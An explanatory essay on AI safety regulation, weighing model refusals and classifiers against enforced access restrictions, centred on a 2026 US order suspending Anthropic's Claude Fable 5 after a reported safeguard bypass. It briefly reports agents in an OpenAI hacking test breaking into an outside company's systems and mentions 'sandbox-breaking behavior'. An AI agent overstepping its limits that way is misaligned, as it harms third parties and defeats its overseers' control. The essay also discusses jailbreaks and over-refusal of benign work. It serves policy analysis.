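# Whether AI regulation should accept model refusals as adequate safeguards

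## What refusals and access restrictions are

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can provide dual-use knowledge, which can be useful or dangerous depending on who has it. For example, someone who finds a flaw in a program may want to repair it or use it to break in. The companies that build the models try to limit the harm, and where a law requires them to reduce the risk, they need measures that a regulator will accept.

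Those measures fall into two groups. A *behavioural safeguard* allows or blocks a response based on what a user asks or what the model answers. It can be a *model-level refusal*, which is the model's trained tendency to decline certain requests, or a *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. An *enforced access restriction* limits who can use a capability, or what a system can reach, regardless of what the model does. It can be an identity check or a network that gives the model no route to the internet. The dispute over whether behavioural safeguards should be enough to satisfy a rule depends largely on how the two groups work and how they fail.

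### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its initial training, on an enormous body of writing, does not teach it to reliably refuse dangerous requests, so developers later train it to refuse them.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains models to follow its policies on sensitive requests. In the first stage, the developer gives a model a sensitive request and the written policy for that kind of request, tells it to consult the policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the model on the request and the good answer, so that it learns to follow the policy without seeing it.

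In the second stage, the model answers many requests, a scoring model grades each answer, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers have often trained the scoring model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it learns to predict which one they would pick. In classic refusal training, the score depends on whether the model refused when it should have. OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion, grades the content of the answer instead. The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures compliance with the policy, each between 0 and 1. As an invented example, a full answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for compliance, for a reward of 0.1. A general outline without the dangerous detail might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so over many rounds training would shift the model towards the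 outline.

OpenAI replaced classic refusal training with safe-completion training because the older method was brittle. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier model trained with the older method, the same technical question about pyrotechnics in two wordings. It fully answered one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. In a controlled comparison, safe-completion training did better than refusal training on such dual-use requests and about as well on openly malicious ones.

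Training a model to refuse only changes how likely it is to refuse. No line of code in the finished model forbids an answer. The same request can draw different answers on different tries, which is why Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each of about 9,000 test prompts and graded each one separately. Developers can therefore report refusals only as a rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for the Astra model on tests with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its behavioural safeguards. Blocking harmless requests is the opposite error, called *over-refusal*. OpenAI tracks it alongside unsafe answers in its safety overview of the same model, because a developer can always reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

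Unlike a refusal, a permission check does not depend on how a request is worded. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, lets an approved organisation give up to 75 people "Red Team Access", a level of service for professionals who test defences by attacking them. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, if an organisation on its developer console exceeds the limit, all of that organisation's workspaces lose this access until the number comes back down. Permission checks fail for other reasons, such as a stolen login, a reviewer approving the wrong applicant or an administrator ticking the wrong box.

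### One request through eight layers

Suppose a security engineer has just fixed a published flaw in her company's software. To confirm the fix works, she asks a model to write a small program that exploits the flaw. An attacker looking for companies that have not yet fixed the flaw would ask for the same program.

The earliest layer is *capability removal*, in which the developer keeps a dangerous ability out of the model by filtering the training data or by making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Removal depends only on the topic, so neither the engineer nor the attacker would get help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's strategy, calls removal the ideal but says that unlearning has remained technically elusive and may rule out too many beneficial uses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*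 (Wybitul, 2025) adds that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without deleting it.

A model that has the ability to fulfil a request may still refuse it. The developer builds in this model-level refusal, which depends on the conversation. The engineer can explain that the system is hers and that her employer has authorised the test, but the attacker can type the same thing. Wybitul argues that better training alone cannot tell the two apart, because any context a model infers from a chat comes from the user, who can make it up.

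The next safeguard is the safety classifier, which the developer runs on its own servers alongside the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical company, with one classifier that checks every request and rejects the harmful ones, and another that checks the request and the draft answer together. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic trained classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The engineer's request is high-risk dual use because it asks for an exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals routinely do such work, and that its legitimacy depends on who does it and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only text cannot determine either, so the company blocks the whole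 category for general users until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

It also blocks many harmless requests, as what it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, knowing that some benign work would suffer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic described its protection as equally strong. Sometimes what is blocked depends on a technical feature of the task. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic let everyone search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocked the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often work. Whether our engineer was blocked would depend on the kind of file she had, regardless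 of who she was. Classifiers also have to be fast, which tends to make them less capable than the model they guard, and Wybitul notes that adversaries can exploit the gap.

*Account monitoring* tracks a user's record over time. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Monitoring takes the engineer's history into account, but this may not help her, because someone who tests exploits for a living will set off the same alarms as a criminal. Monitoring often takes effect only after the model has answered, and a banned user may open a new account unless the company checks identities. It also requires stored records and people to read them.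 When Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* opened its new tiers in October 2026, most customers on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock could not join because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated flags.

The engineer's identity fully matters only under *vetted access*, which a company gives to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a case almost identical to hers. An ordinary user who asks for the exploit is blocked or offered safer help, such as a tool that scans for vulnerable versions. A vetted defender gets the working exploit with documentation. If that defender then asks the model to run it against a live system on the internet, the model declines and proposes a check that involves no attack. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a variant for a smaller group under stronger verification, will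 also run the exploit against a live system.

The checks resemble those of a bank. Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show evidence such as a recognised accreditation, and Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for the highest tier. Access can still pass from someone who was vetted to someone who was not, so OpenAI forbids customers to resell vetted access or build it into products for others. Vetting can also shut out honest people, such as researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate.

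In a *staged release*, the developer gives a new model to a few organisations first and to more later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model to a small group that maintains critical software. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that this gave the group time to repair flaws before similar models reached everyone else. OpenAI did something comparable with Astra in September. Fortune (2026) reported that the first users included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. If the engineer's employer is not among the first users, she has to wait. The protection lasts only until a rival releases a model of similar strength.

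All these layers, except for capability removal and the refusals themselves, depend on the developer keeping the model on machines it controls. Developers do this by *withholding the weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run a private copy with no classifier, account or vetting, and can retrain the refusals away. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, gives both the engineer and the attacker this access from the start. A closed model's weights are protected by the developer's own security, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many employees can access the weights alone.

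The last layer concerns AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line or a browser. *Limits on tools and data* restrict what the agent can reach. Shah and colleagues borrow the idea from computer security, where one plans for an untrusted insider, and it covers harm that no user intended. In 2026, for example, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of an outside company. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and tightened isolation and network controls. The developer sets these limits during training, but in ordinary use the customer often does. The engineer's employer could run the agent inside a closed test network, so that no request, honest or otherwise, would lead to an attack on a stranger's server. This doesn't rely on the customer keeping a promise, as OpenAI's terms do when they require vetted users to stay within systems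 they own or may test. The limits fail when somebody configures them badly or gives the agent more access than the task requires.

### Why the line is not clean

Classifiers run outside the model, and a developer can replace them without changing it. They are still behavioural safeguards rather than enforced restrictions because, like refusals, they depend on a judgement about content, which can be wrong in the same way. The monitors that OpenAI uses to halt an agent mid-task are classifiers, so they too are behavioural safeguards, even though they stop the agent by force.

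Vetted access is the harder case because it often means setting a classifier to refuse less. OpenAI says that approved defenders receive "lower classifier-based refusals", and it trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive, with little added skill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model, with Fable open to everyone under strong safeguards and Mythos available to organisations that apply. The identity check is a fixed rule, but it controls only official access. A member of the public who got past Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos without applying. For people outside the programme, the restriction is therefore about as strong as the classifier.

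One way to sort the mixed cases is to ask which restrictions would still hold if the model complied with every request and every classifier let everything through. Withheld weights and a closed network would hold. A staged release would hold if outsiders had no access to the model, but not if they could use it behind filters. Wybitul considers a version of vetted access that would pass this test, with separate models for separate groups and the dangerous knowledge missing from the public one, but judges it impractical because a company might have to maintain dozens of models. Wybitul's preferred scheme checks credentials only after the system has recognised that an answer belongs to a restricted subject. The form available today would fail the test because it relies on a classifier to recognise those answers.

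### Three kinds of rule

The form of a rule determines what a regulator can demand of these layers. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three approaches, which can be illustrated with a meat-processing plant. A *prescriptive rule*, which they call technology-based regulation, names the measure a firm must take, such as installing a particular kind of chiller. A *performance-based rule* sets a required result, such as a maximum bacteria count in the meat, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A *management-based rule* requires the firm to analyse its own risks and to write and follow a plan for managing them. The US Department of Agriculture adopted a rule of this kind in 1996, under which each plant must identify where contamination could enter its process, set its own limits at those points, monitor them and keep records.

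For AI, a prescriptive rule might require identity checks for a listed capability, and a performance-based rule might cap the share of dangerous requests that a product answers. Under a management-based rule, the company would decide in its own plan whether refusals are enough, though a regulator could review the plan and disagree.

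## The 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether behavioural safeguards were enough for a public release. The government had published no standard for AI safeguards, so it used export-control law against Anthropic's newest models, and the public version was offline until July 1. The outcome of the dispute is the closest the US has come to an official ruling on the question.

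### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong behavioural safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyber defence. About 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, already had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

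Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched the public version, and set a wider safety margin than in any earlier release. Blocked requests went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened so often that outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the older model took over every time on one of their tests, ProgramBench.

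In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. It says none of them found a *universal jailbreak*, which unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic also concedes that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrower jailbreaks and that somebody will probably find universal ones in time. It therefore kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and shut down successful attacks.

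On the evening of June 11, two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

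In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, or face criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the terms. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but Anthropic says the letter contained no specifics. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this legal power. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) explains that others doubted the power applied, because customers use these models on the developer's servers and export rules do not cover remote access.

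The order restricted access only by nationality, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone, including Americans. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that he thinks the administration wanted that result all along. Whatever the intention, a company that cannot tell which users a rule excludes can comply only by closing the service to everyone.

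### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon has not published its report. According to Anthropic, the bypass led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the software in the test contained flaws that were already publicly known or had been planted by the researchers. The test therefore did not show Fable discovering an unknown flaw in software that people rely on.

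Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers no *uplift*, meaning nothing beyond what other available tools already offered. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had worked only on the probably harmless requests in its safety margin.

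A senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox Business also reported that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. This contradicts Anthropic's account, and on this point Anthropic has the better evidence. Moussouris judged the behaviour in the report to be ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. This evidence is not fully independent, since Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reader and ran the comparison itself, but the government has published nothing to counter it.

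Much of the government's complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". Fox Business' sources said officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI security. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. One told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection, and another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

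A more persuasive argument for the order holds even if the bypass was not dangerous in itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too great a cyber risk to release publicly without safeguards, so an easy way past them could be a national security risk. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the outputs Amazon obtained were not dangerous, but it can't show how much further a more determined attacker might have got. The thousands of hours of testing are more relevant to that question, though they show only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet. An official could reasonably have wanted a few days to check, but the 90-minute deadline left no time to do so.

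Stamos organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories on the evening of June 14, while Reuters reported more than 80 that day. By June 16 there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories, who included security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

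Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about the bypass but better evidence about the harm from the shutdown, which the signatories could judge from their own work. Mozilla, for example, had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox. Moussouris also predicted that any attempt to fix the bypass would only make Fable worse at defence.

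### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. The government made its first concession on June 26, allowing limited use of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. He attached a list of more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and allowed their foreign employees to use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he did not mention Fable and kept the right to change the list at any time.

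Mythos, the less guarded version, came back first. It had a short list of known users, whereas Fable's main protection against public misuse was the set of safeguards in dispute. Officials did not rely only on Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users. Semafor reported that they had worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. Under the June 26 letter, the government, rather than Anthropic, chose who could use Mythos.

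Fable became available again after Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It did not say how many attempts that figure is based on. The figure measures resistance to one known technique that the classifier was trained to block, so it is a poor guide to how Fable would fare against a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was right that a fix would hinder defenders and other honest users, though wrong that nobody could fix the bypass.

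On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed in return to detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell the government of any malicious activity. The department could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

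Anthropic made more detailed promises in its own announcement. It said it would give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards before releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to notify agencies of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government research. It has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

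Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for a wider group. The limit continued after the dispute ended, and in September only selected US organisations could use Mythos's successor, Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What the government accepted, and on what evidence

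The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, should have provided the best evidence. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI has said nothing in public. NIST, its parent agency, listed no CAISI publication on Fable as of early December 2026.

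The likely reason for the silence is a White House instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal reported in early June. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the unit publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report. Cairncross also took part in the June 15 talks with Anthropic. NIST's list includes assessments, published after the ban, of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the ban was either partial or temporary.

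Even if Anthropic relayed the verdict accurately, it does not explain why the government considered the model too dangerous on June 12 but acceptable on June 30. CAISI's researchers apparently thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too, so their tests would be a reason to doubt that the order was necessary. The known changes between those dates were a classifier aimed at one technique and a set of promises.

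For Fable, the government accepted behavioural safeguards. The order was based on a fear of foreign military intelligence, but the settlement did not require nationality checks or vetting of ordinary users. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries before the order. An intelligence officer who evaded that block with a false account would have faced much the same defences in July as in June, plus the new classifier. For Mythos, the government insisted on a list of named organisations. This was close to the arrangement Anthropic had chosen on June 9. The main difference was that the government now had a say in which organisations were included.

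The undertakings in the June 30 letter, as Thomas and colleagues report them, all concern whether Anthropic looks for problems, fixes them and tells the government. None sets a refusal rate, an amount of testing or a limit on what a jailbreak may expose. This fits the earlier complaint about seriousness and suggests that officials were judging the developer more than the classifier. The arrangement resembles what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, but nobody outside the talks has seen a plan that Anthropic could be checked against.

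This reading is partly guesswork, because the government never explained its decision. After the June 26 letter, Wingrove and Metz reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X, in vague terms, that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

### The missing criteria

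On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what technical evaluations the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had held all models to one standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction.

An administration official had told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, but did not say how anyone would measure this. Two weeks after the order, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

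The department has fairly regularly used private letters to impose export rules on sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concern particular trading partners, though, and the article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Foreign governments had no more warning than the company. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and the order took it away within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone needs in a shared crisis.

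Few of these critics think the government should have no power to stop a release. Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* outlines a possible process in three reforms.

The first is for the Commerce Department to publish its criteria and for Congress to put them into law. The criteria would define which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency rather than a bug to patch, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. Some technical details could stay classified.

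The second would separate testing from enforcement. CAISI would review models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, could restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director to do this. The Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement, so it wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

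The third reform covers emergencies. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

These rules would have made the June order much easier to contest. A written finding would have shown whether officials believed that the bypass gave access to Mythos' full abilities, and a CAISI review would have tested that belief. But the emergency standard seems too strict. Nobody claimed in June that the bypass had harmed anyone, so under this rule the government would have had to wait until an attacker used it. For a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than nearly all human experts, a finding that severe harm is likely should be enough to justify at least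 a short suspension. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable order, which ended sooner.

The proposal is also more specific about when the government may take a model down than about what a developer must show to restore it. The House members had asked Lutnick about both. In Fable's case, the question about restoring the model was whether a classifier that stops one known technique is enough. Under the Council's criteria, the next developer would still have to negotiate the answer.

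## Three views on what regulators should accept

The settlement over Fable left open whether a classifier is the right kind of protection for regulators to ask for. Writers on AI policy have given three answers, though hardly anyone holds one of them in a pure form. Some would accept behavioural safeguards that pass demanding tests. Others would require enforced access restrictions for the most dangerous capabilities. A third group thinks regulators should concentrate on something other than the model, such as what people do with it or the company that builds it.

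### Accepting safeguards that pass demanding tests

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite approaches to releasing models with strong hacking skills. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported in May that Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a select few, while OpenAI had given GPT‑5.5 to every customer who wanted it, relying on safeguards to keep it from providing exploits for unknown flaws. Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach in June, when it launched Fable. It said it had hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and judged its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

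Anthropic was defending a product, but its defence is easy to turn into an argument about rules:

1. A rule should fix the result a developer must achieve and leave the means open.
2. A capable model has a great many harmless uses, and keeping it from the public gives all of them up.
3. Classifiers with a wide safety margin, combined with refusals and monitoring, can make a model "very difficult to misuse".
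4. Testers can measure whether a given set of safeguards achieves this.
5. So a regulator should accept behavioural safeguards that pass demanding tests.

The usual argument for performance-based rules, which set the required result rather than the method, is stronger in AI because the methods change so fast. A 2024 rule requiring classic refusal training would have locked in a technique that OpenAI replaced the next year because it was brittle.

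Anthropic's argument depends mostly on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose. If the margin is wide, a typical jailbreak only unblocks some of those requests. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks minor, and distinguishes them from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour. The company expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. Its argument can hold with imperfect safeguards, provided that serious jailbreaks are rare and take a lot of resources to develop, and that friendly testers find them before criminals do.

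Anthropic accepted the false alarms "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Someone who uses Fable to draft contracts or analyse sales figures would rarely notice the classifiers.

A performance-based rule might use a measure like Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many distinct offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A regulator could require, for example, that a month of expert attacks turn up nothing above a certain score. Amazon's bypass would have scored very low on the first criterion, since much weaker models gave the same results.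 But the draft, published in June, had no pass mark. Its example of the most severe jailbreak was one already being used to devastate power grids or banks, and a regulator would want to act well before that.

The obvious objection is that testing can reveal a jailbreak but can never show that none exists, and once a model is public, anyone can keep looking for one. Anthropic replies that an attacker has to get past several layers, and that the company watches for misuse and updates its classifiers as it learns of new techniques. This is a good reply for most hacking, because a long campaign against many targets needs continued access to the model, and a company that notices the campaign can cut it short. The reply is much weaker for biological weapons, where a few answers might be all someone needs and no later update can take them back. A regulator that accepted filters for both would have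 reason to demand far more testing in biology.

The margin itself is also a problem. An average of 5% hides that biologists and security engineers are blocked far more often than accountants. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the original classifiers triggered even on requests that were almost certainly benign. The company redrew the boundary so that many fewer harmless biology questions would trigger them. This helped honest users, but a regulator that had approved Fable because of its wide margin would now be supervising a different safeguard. A performance-based rule would therefore have to require new tests whenever the developer moves the boundary.

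Anthropic always combined filters with restricted access, keeping the less guarded version, Mythos, for organisations it had chosen. *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI, called this split reasonable "while security teams continue their work", which endorses it for a transitional period. People who want enforced restrictions think safeguards should rely more on limiting access to chosen users, and for longer.

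### Requiring access restrictions for the most dangerous capabilities

Some dangerous requests don't need a jailbreak because they look ordinary. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might well ask it, and so might someone with worse intentions. From cases like this one can build an argument for restricting access:

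1. Whether a dual-use request is harmful depends on its "real-world context", meaning who makes it and why.
2. A model or classifier infers that context from text the user supplies, and an adversary can easily fabricate it.
3. Identity checks, institutional affiliations and official certificates provide context that is much harder to fake.
4. For the most dangerous capabilities, a wrong guess does too much damage for anyone to rely on the text.
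5. So for those capabilities, rules should require a check on the user.

Wybitul proposes the first three steps mainly for companies, but hopes the scheme would give regulators an alternative to blunt rules. A regulator would have to add the last two steps.

The broader idea dates from GPT‑3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use an AI system without handing it over, which requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. A developer can put use controls in the software or in the procedure for getting access. To keep its model from diagnosing patients, for example, it could remove medical text from the training data or screen out users who want a diagnosis tool.

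Shevlane argued mainly against trying to make a dual-use technology safe by publishing only part of it, because "there exists no sweet spot" at which people know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the final piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can change the rules later and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

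Refusals and classifiers also count as structured access because they are software controls on use. Both Fable and Mythos would qualify. Later writers go further, arguing that some capabilities must be controlled through procedure.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make the strongest case of this kind in *Know Your Scientist*. Writing about specialist tools that design proteins or predict their structure, they call content checks "fundamentally ill-suited to biology". Current software cannot reliably predict whether a new protein would be dangerous, and searching for resemblance to known pathogens inherently misses novel designs. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because the science it would need doesn't exist yet.

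Their alternative is modelled on rules against money laundering, which require a bank to know who its customers are and watch for unusual patterns, rather than recognise every criminal transfer on sight. A researcher would apply for a tool through a university, company or other institution, which would vouch for the researcher and could lose its own access if it repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tool. The host would then compare what each person produced with the purpose they had declared. A reviewer would let someone working on influenza vaccines continue after generating sequences that resemble viral proteins, because that work is expected to produce them. The same output from someone who had claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer inquiry. Hosts would share a list of people who had lost access, so that a banned user couldn't move to another platform.

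*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts such tools into four levels of risk and would allow open release only at the lowest level. A developer who hosts a tool could accept weaker proof that a user is legitimate than one who lets users download the model, because the host can still monitor use and keep guardrails in place. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

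In cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three approaches for developers: promoting the use of low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and restricting the most dangerous to a few defenders or, in the extreme case, to the developer and governments. These approaches are meant as much to get tools to defenders as to keep them from attackers. The report criticizes developers for often judging a capability by its potential for misuse without asking whether important defenders could use it safely.

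Access restrictions are also easier for regulators to audit than refusals. An inspector can pick fifty approved users at random and ask for the evidence behind each approval. A refusal rate depends on which prompts the testers tried, so the inspector has to repeat the tests or trust whoever ran them. After an attack, access records help investigators trace it to a named person.

All of this fits a specialist tool much better than a general chatbot. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside research institutions need software that could design a pandemic agent, whereas many people have good reasons to use a language model. A rule for a general model must either keep the whole model from the public or restrict certain subjects within it. Restricting subjects again relies on a classifier, as Wybitul's scheme does.

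Wybitul expects the burden on users to be small. The scheme would sort sensitive subjects into fine-grained categories, with stricter checks for the riskier ones. Even a badly calibrated version that required verification for every question about pathogens would add a step to only an estimated 0.85% of queries, and a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user. A regulator might prefer this cruder version, because recognising that a question concerns pathogens is easier than guessing what the user intends. Both versions would still rely on a filter to determine when to ask for credentials.

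SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) proposes combining refusals with user vetting and the removal of dangerous capabilities. Of its 542 test prompts on biology, it says models should refuse 249 for everybody. They should refuse another 149 for the general public but answer them for verified researchers, though the paper concedes that nobody has systematically deployed the user checks this would need. It also says developers should remove the most dangerous material from the training data and back this up with refusals, with an exception only for researchers who test whether the removal worked.

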